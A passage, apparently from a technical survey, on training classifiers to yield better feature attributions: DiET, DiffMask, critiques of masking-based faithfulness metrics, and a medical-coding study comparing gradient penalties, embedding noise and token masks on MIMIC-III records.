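FLAT gives each word one score for all texts. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, instead learned a separate mask for each input to an image classifier, then tuned the classifier to work with these masks. Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), is based on an explanation of why attributions highlight irrelevant features. Many attribution methods score a feature by how much the prediction changes when it is removed. If a classifier tells cows from camels, removing the sky should have no effect. But painting the sky grey produces an image unlike any in the training data, which alone may change the prediction and lead the attribution to mark the sky as important.

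One remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, but that model may have its own biases. Bhalla and colleagues instead train the classifier not to react when irrelevant features are removed. Their experiments used only images, but Edin, Borgholt and colleagues later adapted the method to hospital records.

### The smallest mask that keeps the output

A mask $m$ has a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to remove. Removed features get replacement values $q$ from a fixed distribution $Q$, such as colours close to the dataset's average. The masked input is

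$$x_s(m,q) = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The explanation is the mask with the fewest 1s that keeps the model's output $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$m(f,x,Q) = \arg\min_{m'} \lVert m'\rVert_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\,\lVert f(x_s(m',q)) - f(x)\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\lVert m'\rVert_0$ counts the 1s in the mask, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute changes in the label probabilities. In the "painfully dull" review, "negative" had a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.90 on "painfully dull" alone. Both label probabilities change by 0.05, a total of 0.10, so this two-word mask is acceptable for $\varepsilon = 0.15$. If "negative" had a probability of 0.80 on "dull" alone, the total change would be 0.30, which is too large for a mask that keeps only that word to be acceptable.

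### When the mask recovers the signal

To say what a correct mask would be, Bhalla and colleagues split each input into a signal and a distractor:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x\odot m), \qquad p\big(y \mid x\odot(1-m)\big) = p(y).$$

The first condition requires the signal $x \odot m$ to contain as much information about the label as the whole input. The second requires the distractor to contain none. If several masks meet both conditions, the smallest one defines which part of the input is signal and which is distractor. The signal may differ from the object itself. For example, if the camels in a dataset usually stand on sand, the sand is also part of the signal.

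The central theorem states that the smallest output-preserving mask recovers the signal under these assumptions:

- The model is ideal, meaning that it gives the true label probabilities for every real input.
- The model is "$Q$-robust", meaning that $Q$ yields smaller masks on average than any other choice of replacement values.
- The signal is not redundant, meaning that the smallest mask that meets the first condition also meets the second.

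In their proof, Bhalla and colleagues replace each distractor with a distractor from another real image. The result still looks like a real image, so an ideal model gives the right probabilities for it, and the smallest mask that preserves those probabilities is the signal. Since $Q$ yields the smallest masks for a $Q$-robust model, they conclude that it must yield the same masks.

The last step has a gap because the first assumption covers only real images, not images that are almost entirely grey. A model could classify real images perfectly but, when all except one pixel is greyed out, output "cow" if the remaining pixel is on the left and "camel" if it is on the right. A one-pixel mask, smaller than the signal, could then preserve either prediction without explaining it. The theorem therefore also has to assume that the model does not use the mask's shape to predict the label.

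Redundancy is probably the more common problem. Suppose every negative review in a dataset contains "dull" and "tedious", and every positive one contains "gripping" and "lively". The signal in a negative review includes both words, because if the mask left one out, the remaining text would still reveal the label. But the smallest mask that preserves the output needs only one of them, even if the model uses both.

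The choice between "dull" and "tedious" is also arbitrary. A trivial edit could therefore switch the explanation from one to the other, just as a tiny change flips the explanation of the max function. Reviews often contain several words that point to the same label, so the theorem gives little assurance for text.

### Learning the masks and tuning the model

Checking every possible mask would take far too long, so DiET lets mask values lie between 0 and 1 and adjusts them by gradient descent. It also replaces the strict limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty. With $f_0$ as the original model and $f$ as the copy being tuned, the losses for the masks and the model are

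$$L_{\text{mask}} = \lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_s)\rVert_1,$$

$$L_{\text{model}} = \lVert f(x)-f(x_s)\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert f_0(x)-f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The mask loss rewards small masks that preserve the output. The first term of the model loss makes the tuned model agree with itself on full and masked images. A model that gave the same output for every image would achieve this perfectly, so the second term keeps the tuned model close to the original. Neither loss uses the correct labels. The procedure is as follows:

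1. Copy the original model, and start with masks that keep every pixel.
2. Hold the model fixed and adjust each image's mask to reduce the mask loss.
3. Round the mask values to 0 or 1, keeping a set share of the pixels.
4. Hold the masks fixed and adjust the model to reduce the model loss.
5. Return to step 2, and keep fewer pixels in each new round.

Rounding changes the masks abruptly, which can make training unstable, so it is important to remove pixels gradually. Each mask value covers a block of pixels so that the masks form coherent shapes. Larger blocks look tidier but can hide informative pixels.

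DiET needs access to the model's weights and training data, although it may not need all of the data. On a dataset of digits, Bhalla and colleagues tuned one model on the full training set of 8,835 images and another on 1,500 unlabelled images. With 95% of the pixels masked, the first model's accuracy was 96.6% and the second's was 93.7%.

### Recovering planted evidence in images

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with three datasets. The first, Hard MNIST, places a large digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractions. The second contains chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia, with a barely visible patch of noise added to every "normal" image. When the researchers moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the original model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it must have relied on the patch. The third, CelebA,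 contains celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour.

The original models were all more than 96% accurate. The tuned models gave the same label as the originals on 99.6% of Hard MNIST images, 100% of X-rays and 99.5% of CelebA photographs. When the tuned models received only the masked images, agreement was 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%.

On Hard MNIST and the X-rays, the correct explanation is known. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the highlighted pixels and the digit or patch.

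| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Simple gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

Each method highlighted as many pixels as the correct explanation contains, so an overlap of 0.821 means that about 90% of DiET's pixels were in the right place. For 0.461, the share is about 63%. (FullGrad and Grad-CAM are gradient-based methods that also use the network's inner layers.)

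These results support the masks more than they support the diagnosis behind DiET. When Bhalla and colleagues masked the true distractor in the X-rays, the original model's probabilities changed by only 0.0032 in total. The simple gradient and SmoothGrad still missed the patch almost entirely, so their failure must have a cause other than the model's sensitivity to erasure. The comparison also changes the model and the attribution method together. It does not include learned masks on the original model or gradient methods on the tuned one, so searching for masks may have produced most of the improvement without any tuning.

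For CelebA, where nobody knows the full signal, Bhalla and colleagues masked 80% of the pixels and measured the tuned model's accuracy. It was 96.0% when they masked the least important pixels, 58.7% for random pixels and 33.9% for the most important ones. This shows only that the tuned model does not use the pixels outside DiET's masks, which DiET had trained it to ignore. Bhalla and colleagues take the result as evidence that those pixels contain no information about hair colour, but the original model might have used them and still given the same labels as the tuned model.

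DiET also withstood a manipulation of the model. Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers whose gradients pointed to the top-left corner of every image, whatever the classifier relied on. On the X-rays, FullGrad's overlap fell from 0.528 to 0.004, while DiET's fell from 0.821 to 0.631. This manipulation changes the model's weights, and the experiments did not test whether a small change to an image would move its mask. Bhalla and colleagues added random noise to images only to measure accuracy. With moderate noise on Hard MNIST, accuracy was 96.1% for DiET and 89.2% for the original model. With the strongest noise on CelebA, accuracy was 33.5% for DiET and 43.8% for the original model.

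### DiffMask and frozen models

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) introduced DiffMask in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* It learns masks for text without changing the model. Small added networks use the model's hidden layers to predict which tokens are unnecessary. Training minimises the number of tokens kept while limiting how far the output may change. A learned vector, fitted to the model, replaces each removed token. DiET instead tunes the model to suit the replacement.

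DiffMask uses the hidden layers to avoid what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. They trained a model to decide whether a list of digits contains more of one digit than another, for example more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, the smallest mask that preserves it keeps only one 8. But the model was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

DiffMask's networks receive only what the model has computed up to a given layer. At the embedding layer, before the model had combined the digits with the question, DiffMask kept every digit. One layer later, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. DiET optimises each mask directly, without this restriction, so it would probably keep a single 8.

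On a BERT sentiment classifier, DiffMask removed 46.3% of the tokens, and the F1 score changed only from 37.9% to 38.3%. The attributions varied little across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. As with REGEX, this measures stability across training runs, not across texts.

DiffMask leaves the model unchanged, so it explains the model people actually use. But that model has not learned to classify texts with missing tokens, so its output on them may be arbitrary. More recently, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train the model itself to output a small set of features that is sufficient for its prediction, and report comparable predictive performance. A small sufficient set can still leave out redundant evidence, so the problem with "dull" and "tedious" remains.

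### Why mask training can distort masking scores

The main faithfulness test in the DiET experiments masks the least important pixels and measures how well the model still predicts. DiET trains the model to keep its output under this kind of masking, with similar replacement colours. A high score therefore partly reflects this training, whether or not the explanations improved.

B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to make their explanations accurate, show how large this effect can be. On Hard MNIST, their explanations overlapped with the digit about as well as DiET's did (0.465 against 0.461), but they did much worse on the masking test. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to B-cos networks being sensitive to changes in the distractor. If so, the poor result reflects the model's reaction to masking rather than the quality of its explanations. A similar effect appeared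 with REGEX, where even random words became more sufficient.

Text classifiers can differ greatly in how they react to masking, even without mask training. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, masked tokens in order of their Integrated Gradients scores until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens masked by that point. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa had almost the same F1 scores (0.903 and 0.907) but fidelity scores of 0.304 and 0.118. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

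This does not necessarily mean that RoBERTa's explanations were worse. About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic, so a model that keeps its label is usually right. Masking can also have erratic effects. For example, a classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a film review, a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words lowered this to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%.

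Masking can even work like an adversarial attack. In a news item about a Venezuelan recall vote, replacing "vote" with "election" changed the predicted topic from world news to business, and so did masking "vote". A classifier whose label changes this easily gets a high fidelity score, although an ordinary robustness test would count the change as a failure. In a revised version of the study, *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

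They also tested 32 adversarially trained models and found no consistent effect on fidelity. On unaltered texts from Civil Comments, another toxicity dataset, BERT's fidelity rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on which attack supplied the training texts. On SST-2, it stayed between 0.45 and 0.50, close to the original 0.49.

Masking scores can differ between models even when the explanations are perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first uses weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the inputs one at a time in the correct order gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs, and training with small masks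 encourages this.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues list eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead for this reason, including the papers on DiET, REGEX and Chen and Ji's original word masks. They suggest rescaling the scores so that the worst possible ordering of a text's tokens gets 0 and the best gets 1. In their tests, this often changed which model ranked highest but rarely changed which attribution method ranked highest for a given model. The rescaled score still depends on the model's outputs for masked texts, and rescaling doesn't show whether those outputs are meaningful.

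### Making masked inputs familiar

The main reply to the circularity objection is that masking scores are least trustworthy for models that have not trained on masks. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, consider a BERT model trained to classify single words. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token, but the training data did not favor any label for that token. The model's output, and therefore the importance score, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

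Hase and colleagues therefore added a randomly masked copy of every training text, with the same label. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Mask training often worsened sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so it did not simply inflate the scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. This makes sense because a model that tolerates missing words may keep its prediction even after losing important ones. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, both scores improved for Integrated Gradients and worsened for LIME. Hase and colleagues argue that it "would be a mistake" to prefer ordinary models for their better scores, since odd inputs can easily push such models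 to extreme confidence.

This defence applies less well to DiET because its masks are not random. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) warn that masks chosen by an explanation method can leak the label through their shape. A mask in the shape of a 7 identifies the digit even if every pixel inside it is blank. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the model on random masks and, during the test, never remove more of the input than they removed during fine-tuning.

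The F-Fidelity paper tested its measure by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so that the correct ranking was known. In one image experiment, an older test that retrains the model on explanation-based masks ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. For a recurrent network on SST-2, however, the ordinary masking score already ranked them perfectly. F-Fidelity also uses a separate copy of the model, so it no longer tests the original.

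Random masks have drawbacks too. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a Hard MNIST classifier with them, masking the true distractor changed its probabilities by 0.167, compared with 0.107 for the original model and 0.027 for DiET.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) makes the most thorough use of random masks on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the other half. This did not reduce performance on full texts. In a statistical test on the model's internal activations, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after mask training.

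After mask training had made masked texts familiar to the model, Madsen and colleagues compared attribution methods by how much faster performance fell when they masked the highest-scored tokens instead of random ones. On SST-2, masking each token in turn to measure its effect scored 51.6, Integrated Gradients scored 31.8, and input times gradient scored −3.7, which is worse than random. These scores are for the versions of each method that distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. They could not run the same comparison on an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, because masked texts are unfamiliar to it, which would make the measure invalid. Masking scores therefore show which attribution method works best on a mask-trained model, but not whether mask training made the explanations more faithful.

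## Embedding noise and token masks compared on medical coding

In 2024, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues compared three ways of training the same classifier on hospital records: with a gradient penalty, with embedding noise and with token masks. They tested whether the classifier's attributions picked out the words that professional medical coders had marked as evidence. This test avoids the circularity of masking scores because it does not require running the model on texts with missing words, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

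### Two words in two thousand

After a hospital stay, a medical coder reads the patient's records and assigns a code to each diagnosis and procedure, for billing and statistics. In one version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), for example, 427.31 means atrial fibrillation. There are over 140,000 possible codes. A classifier can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the passage that supports each one. An attribution could point to that passage.

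The data come from MIMIC-III, a research collection of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its standard training set has 47,719 discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders reviewed the records from 302 of the hospital stays again and marked the text that justified each code. Edin and colleagues used 181 of the marked summaries for training, 60 for tuning and 61 for testing.

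These predictions are harder to explain than predictions about a film review. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reports that MDACE documents average around 2,000 words, while a marked passage averages about two tokens. A summary also has many codes, and each needs its own attribution.

The coders marked only as much evidence as they needed to justify a code. If a summary mentions hypertension four times, they might mark one mention, and an explanation that highlights the other three loses points. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a paper on medical coding using several AI agents, cites an agreement of 0.97 between the annotators, where 1 is perfect, but that figure describes the annotations after adjudication had settled disagreements. A second team marked all the evidence in some of the same notes, and Beckh and colleagues found 331 codes that both teams had assigned.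 The first team's evidence lay entirely within the second team's for only 55 of them. No explanation can match annotations like these perfectly, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an explanation is bad.

The classifier is about the size of BERT. A RoBERTa encoder, pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes, turns the summary into one vector per token. For each code, the model then uses a separate set of attention weights to compute a probability.

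Edin and colleagues trained a plain baseline on the codes alone and a supervised baseline on both the codes and the marked evidence. The supervised baseline learned from the evidence through a loss that pulls each code's attention weights towards the marked tokens. They ran each baseline and each of the three robust training methods ten times, with different random seeds.

### The three training objectives

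Let $X$ be the token embeddings of a summary, $f(X)$ the model's code probabilities, $y$ the correct codes and $L$ the prediction loss. The gradient penalty gives the objective

$$L(f(X),y) + \lambda_1\,\lVert\nabla_X L(f(X),y)\rVert_2,$$

with $\lambda_1 = 0.00001$. Unlike the penalty in REGEX, it does not include the size of the model's weights, so any benefit must come from the gradient term.

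Embedding noise gives

$$L(f(X),y) + \lambda_2\,L\big(f(X+\varepsilon\tanh(Z^*)),y\big), \qquad Z^* = \arg\max_Z L\big(f(X+\varepsilon\tanh(Z)),y\big),$$

with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the noise can never move an embedding coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$. Edin and colleagues call the method projected gradient descent, but tanh does the job of the projection.

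A training step begins with every entry of $Z$ at zero, so there is no noise. The model processes the summary, and an optimiser adjusts $Z$ to raise the loss. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding for "hypertension" is 0.05 and its entry in $Z$ reaches 1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the coordinate becomes 0.0500076. It could not pass 0.05001 however large the entry grew. The model then processes the clean and the noisy embeddings, and its weights change to reduce the clean loss plus half the noisy loss.

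Token masking adapts distractor erasure tuning to text. It starts from two copies of a trained plain baseline, a frozen teacher $f_t$ and a student $f_s$ that continues to learn. For each batch, the first step is to find a mask $\hat M$ with values between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$\lVert\hat M\rVert_1 + \beta\,\big\lVert f_s(X)-f_s(x_m(X,\hat M))\big\rVert_1, \qquad x_m(X,M) = M\odot X + (1-M)\odot B.$$

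Here $B$ is an empty document, with a start marker, an end marker and nothing but mask tokens in between. The second step rounds the mask to $M$, whose values are all 0 or 1, which leaves about 10% of the features. The third step updates the student to reduce

$$\lVert f_s(X)-f_t(X)\rVert_1 + \lambda_3\,\big\lVert f_s(X)-f_s(x_m(X,M))\big\rVert_1.$$

The weights are $\beta = 0.01$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.5$. In an invented example, teacher and student both give the code for hypertension a probability of 0.90 on the full text, but the student gives it only 0.70 on the masked text. The loss for this code is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If the student raises its masked-text output to 0.90, the loss falls to zero. If it lowers its full-text output to 0.70, the second term falls to zero but the first rises to 0.20, which doubles the loss. Because $\lambda_3$ is below 1, moving the full-text output away from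 the teacher's always adds more to the first term than it removes from the second. This helps explain why mask training left the predictions almost unchanged.

Two details of the published formulas make it unclear whether the student learns to predict from a tenth of the words. First, the mask has a separate value for each number in a token's embedding. If the code follows the formula, the mask can keep part of a token, and the student might receive a tenth of every token's numbers rather than a tenth of the tokens.

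Second, the mask loss adds 1 for each number the mask keeps but only 0.01 for changing a code's probability from 0 to 1. A summary has around 14 codes, so removing almost everything would minimise the loss. Since the masks kept about 10%, the implementation presumably averages the terms instead of summing them, or stops the search early. If it stops early, the masks would not be the smallest ones that preserve the output.

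### How small the noise was

Edin and colleagues do not report the magnitude of their embeddings, so the relative strength of the noise can only be estimated. In models like RoBERTa, token embedding values are typically between a few hundredths and a tenth. If a typical value is 0.05, the noise changes it by at most one part in 5,000. The distance between the embeddings of two different words is usually about the length of an embedding vector, which is thousands of times further than the noise can move an embedding, so training on this noise cannot resemble training on synonyms.

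Noise this small acts as a gradient penalty of about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so its strength can be compared with that of the explicit penalty. If the whole gradient sits in one coordinate, the noise term adds 0.000005 times the gradient's length to the objective, half as much as the explicit penalty. If the gradient is spread evenly over 3,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, the noise term adds about 0.008 times its length, several hundred times as much as the explicit penalty. The true figure lies between these two, provided the search for $Z$ ran long enough to use most of the allowed range, but the number of search steps is not published.

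Edin and colleagues tried penalty weights from 1 down to 0.000001 and noise bounds from 0.001 down to 0.000001, and chose the second-smallest value they tried for both. The experiment therefore tests very weak regularisation, and does not show what effect noise large enough to imitate a change of wording would have.

### Agreement with the marked evidence

Edin and colleagues highlighted the tokens whose attribution scores exceeded a threshold, which they set using the marked evidence in the tuning data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the highlights' token F1 over ten runs. AttInGrad, an attribution method introduced in the same study, multiplies attention weights by input times gradient.

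| Training | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Attention | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 41.5 ± 3.2 |
| Supervised baseline | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 32.2 ± 1.7 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 33.1 ± 1.3 | 32.2 ± 0.6 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 41.2 ± 4.0 |
| Token masks | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 33.4 ± 2.8 | 32.2 ± 1.4 | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 41.9 ± 3.4 |
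| Embedding noise | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 31.4 ± 4.2 | 30.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 8.3 | 39.3 ± 7.1 |

For input times gradient, the gradient penalty raised F1 by 1.4 points and token masks raised it by 1.5. Both gains are about as large as the spread between runs, but they are averages over ten runs with standard errors of only about 0.4 and 0.6, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain them. However, a hospital would train only one model, and if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a model trained with masks would do worse than a plain one about one time in five.

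Embedding noise scored below the plain baseline with all five attribution methods, though chance could explain each difference. If the noise was at least as strong as the explicit penalty, insufficient strength cannot explain why only the penalty helped. The explicit penalty depends on the gradient's overall length, which a few large values can dominate, while the noise penalises the sum of the absolute values. Whether this difference affects explanations is unknown.

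The standard deviations reflect only the differences between training runs, and the test set has only 61 summaries. Edin and colleagues therefore retrained the plain baseline and the three robust models without MDACE's training summaries, then tested them on those summaries plus the original test set, 242 in total.

| Training | Input times gradient | Attention | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 36.4 ± 2.7 | 41.5 ± 1.6 |
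| Gradient penalty | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.1 | 42.2 ± 0.5 |
| Token masks | 33.1 ± 0.9 | 36.8 ± 3.0 | 42.2 ± 1.7 |
| Embedding noise | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 37.7 ± 1.1 | 41.7 ± 0.8 |

The gains for input times gradient persisted in the second set of runs, at just over one point. The AttInGrad score for embedding noise rose from 39.3 to 41.7, and its standard deviation fell from 7.1 to 0.8, so one or two bad runs had probably lowered the first average. Edin and colleagues noticed a similar effect of chance with the gradient penalty, which did better with attention weights this time because none of its ten runs was an outlier. A ranking of training methods by attention-based explanations can therefore change from one set of ten runs to the next.

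In the smaller test, most of the gain from token masks came from codes that the model predicted correctly. The F1 of input times gradient rose from 33.4 to 35.4 for these codes, but only from 27.2 to 27.4 for codes the model missed. This fits the training objective, which mostly requires the mask to preserve codes to which the student gives a high probability. It also benefits users, who see explanations only for the codes a model suggests.

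Neither figure covers codes that the model wrongly suggests. Coders marked no evidence for these codes, so the model's explanations for them are hard to score, as Beckh and colleagues point out. These are the suggestions a coder most needs to catch, and a convincing highlight could make a wrong code easier to accept.

### Why AttInGrad gained more than any training method

For code $j$ and token $i$, AttInGrad's score is

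$$A_{ji}\cdot\Big\lVert X_i\odot\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i}\Big\rVert_2,$$

where $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight and the second factor is the usual score from input times gradient. A token needs both to rank highly. Suppose a bracket has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.01, while "hypertension" has 0.20 and 0.30. Attention alone ranks the bracket first. The products are 0.003 and 0.06, which put "hypertension" far ahead.

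Tokens without letters or digits, such as these brackets, made up 32.2% of the test summaries but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. They often received high attention weights. Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder can store information about nearby words in different places from one run to the next, because the training loss does not penalise where it is stored. Across the ten plain models, the share of such tokens among the five highest-scored tokens had a correlation of −0.89 with the F1 of attention. This would explain why F1 varied so much more between runs for attention than for input times gradient.

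Setting the scores of punctuation tokens to zero raised F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 for attention and from 41.5 to 42.4 for AttInGrad. This simple rule therefore recovers most, but not all, of AttInGrad's advantage over attention. AttInGrad also left far fewer codes without any highlighted token (with the plain model, 3.0% compared with 21.1% for attention).

Edin and colleagues conclude that token masks with AttInGrad (41.9) match the earlier supervised method, which explains predictions with attention weights (42.2). But the plain model reaches 41.5 with AttInGrad, up from 36.6 with attention. Changing the attribution method therefore adds 4.9 points, and mask training adds another 0.4. With AttInGrad, the supervised model scores 43.0, slightly ahead of token masks, but the difference could be due to chance.

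Supervised training on the marked evidence seems to have changed the attention weights more than the model's reasoning. It raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points but that of input times gradient by only 0.4. Edin and colleagues argue that all the attribution methods should have improved if the model had learned to use more sensible words. By the same argument, the gradient penalty and the masks look more promising, because the three gradient-based methods improved together. However, the penalty acts on the gradients used to compute these attributions, so it might make the explanations look better without changing which words the model uses.

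### Faithfulness, accuracy and training time

Edin and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking up to 100 tokens in order of importance (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and by keeping only the top 100 or fewer (sufficiency, where lower is better). Both scores below are for input times gradient. Micro-F1 measures code prediction and pools the decisions on all codes, so common codes count most. The hours are for one training run on an A100 data-centre GPU.

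| Training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Micro-F1 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.75 | 0.17 | 67.7 | 8 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.76 | 0.26 | 67.5 | 8 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.77 | 0.14 | 68.0 | 36 |
| Token masks | 0.76 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 8 + 2.5 |
| Embedding noise | 0.77 | 0.17 | 68.1 | 36 |

The gradient penalty and the masks slightly improved sufficiency, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. Unlike with REGEX, random words did not become more sufficient. Their score stayed at 0.92 with masks and was slightly worse, at 0.95, with the gradient penalty. This control is weak because a hundred random tokens from a long summary will rarely include the two words that matter, so even a model that handles fragments well would no longer make the same prediction.

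The way a model combines repeated evidence also affects these scores. If a summary mentions hypertension twice, a model that needs only one mention keeps its prediction when the other is removed, which gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness. The reverse is true of a model that needs both, because it loses its prediction when either is removed. In a four-input version of this example, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that the best possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the first kind of model and 0.925 for the second, while the best possible sufficiency was 0.325 and 0.65, respectively. Mask training rewards a model for predicting from fewer mentions, so it could lower sufficiency from 0.17 to 0.15 without making any attribution more faithful.

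This problem casts doubt on the medical coding study's comparison of training methods, but comparing attribution methods on one model is safer. On the plain model, AttInGrad beat attention on both comprehensiveness (0.86 against 0.82) and sufficiency (0.22 against 0.29, where lower is better). AttInGrad had higher comprehensiveness than input times gradient but worse sufficiency.

None of the training methods made code prediction less accurate. Micro-F1 rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is within the robust models' standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6. In REGEX, noise and a gradient penalty without the explanation loss lowered F1 by about five points. The much gentler settings here may explain why F1 did not drop.

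The methods differ more clearly in training time than in any of the scores. The gradient penalty and embedding noise each took about 36 hours, four and a half times as long as the plain baseline, because the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient and the noise requires repeated passes through the model for every batch. Token masking takes 2.5 hours because it only fine-tunes a trained model for one pass through the data. For a hospital that already has a trained classifier, masks offer about the same gain in plausibility as the gradient penalty with a small fraction of the computation.

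### Whether the models relied on fewer words

Edin and colleagues expected robust training to stop the models from using words only weakly related to a code, which would also keep those words out of the explanations. They tested this by measuring the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the total score. For input times gradient, the entropy was 0.74 for the plain baseline, 0.74 with the gradient penalty and 0.73 with token masks. For AttInGrad, it was 0.28 for all three. They did not report the entropy for embedding noise.

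The test found no evidence that the models used fewer words, but it does not rule this out. Attribution scores can be spread across many tokens even when the model relies on only a few, and other changes in the scores could have offset a real reduction. Testing this directly would require knowing which words the model used, which is what attribution is meant to find out. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show why plausibility improved.

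The study also does not show whether the explanations became more stable. It did not attack or reword the summaries, so it does not measure how much an attribution would change if a doctor wrote "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension". The spread between seeds reflects retraining, not changes to the text, and two models with the same average F1 could still highlight different words in the same summary.

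### What later work found in the same models

Beckh and colleagues reused all 50 trained models with AttInGrad. They then looked more closely at the supervised run and the unsupervised run with the best explanations. The unsupervised model had been trained with the gradient penalty. They sorted each explanation by how well it matched the marked evidence, counting near misses within ten tokens separately. The supervised model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. The two models' explanations fell into the same category in 74% of cases, but the supervised model had more exact matches and fewer complete misses.

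Many of the misses were not really mistakes. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the highlighted words with the marked ones and found them equivalent in 46% of the supervised model's misses and 53% of the other model's. Examples include "obese" for "obesity" or the same diagnosis elsewhere in the text. F1 counts these as failures. The small advantage of supervised training may partly come from learning which mention coders tend to mark.

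The models sometimes highlighted a drug along with the disease, for example "acyclovir" with "shingles". A coder might reject the drug as evidence, since doctors can prescribe the same drug for several conditions. But the highlight is faithful if the model used the word to predict the code.

Beckh and colleagues also found that the models were more likely to miss a code when the explanation had few words. This fits poorly with the idea behind token masks, that a good model needs only a little evidence. It may reflect the threshold, since codes with no highlighted words had very low probabilities on average (0.002 for the supervised model and 0.102 for the other). The analysis pooled all 50 models, so it does not show whether mask-trained models behaved differently.

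The claim that the method needs no marked evidence holds only for training. Beckh and colleagues note that even the models trained without marked evidence depend on it to set the threshold, the score a token must reach to be highlighted. Setting a threshold takes far fewer examples than training a model, but a hospital with a different code system would still have to mark some of its own records.

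All these results come from one hospital, one model design and an old version of the ICD codes. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) introduces a dataset of newer MIMIC-IV records with evidence marked for codes from the next version, ICD-10. It also examines three coding models that use attention weights as explanations. Researchers could use this dataset to repeat the comparison of noise, penalties and masks.

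## Adversarial noise on attention weights

The model already computes attention weights, so they need no separate attribution method. If users read these weights as the explanation, researchers can add noise to them directly instead of relying on embedding noise to make them stable.

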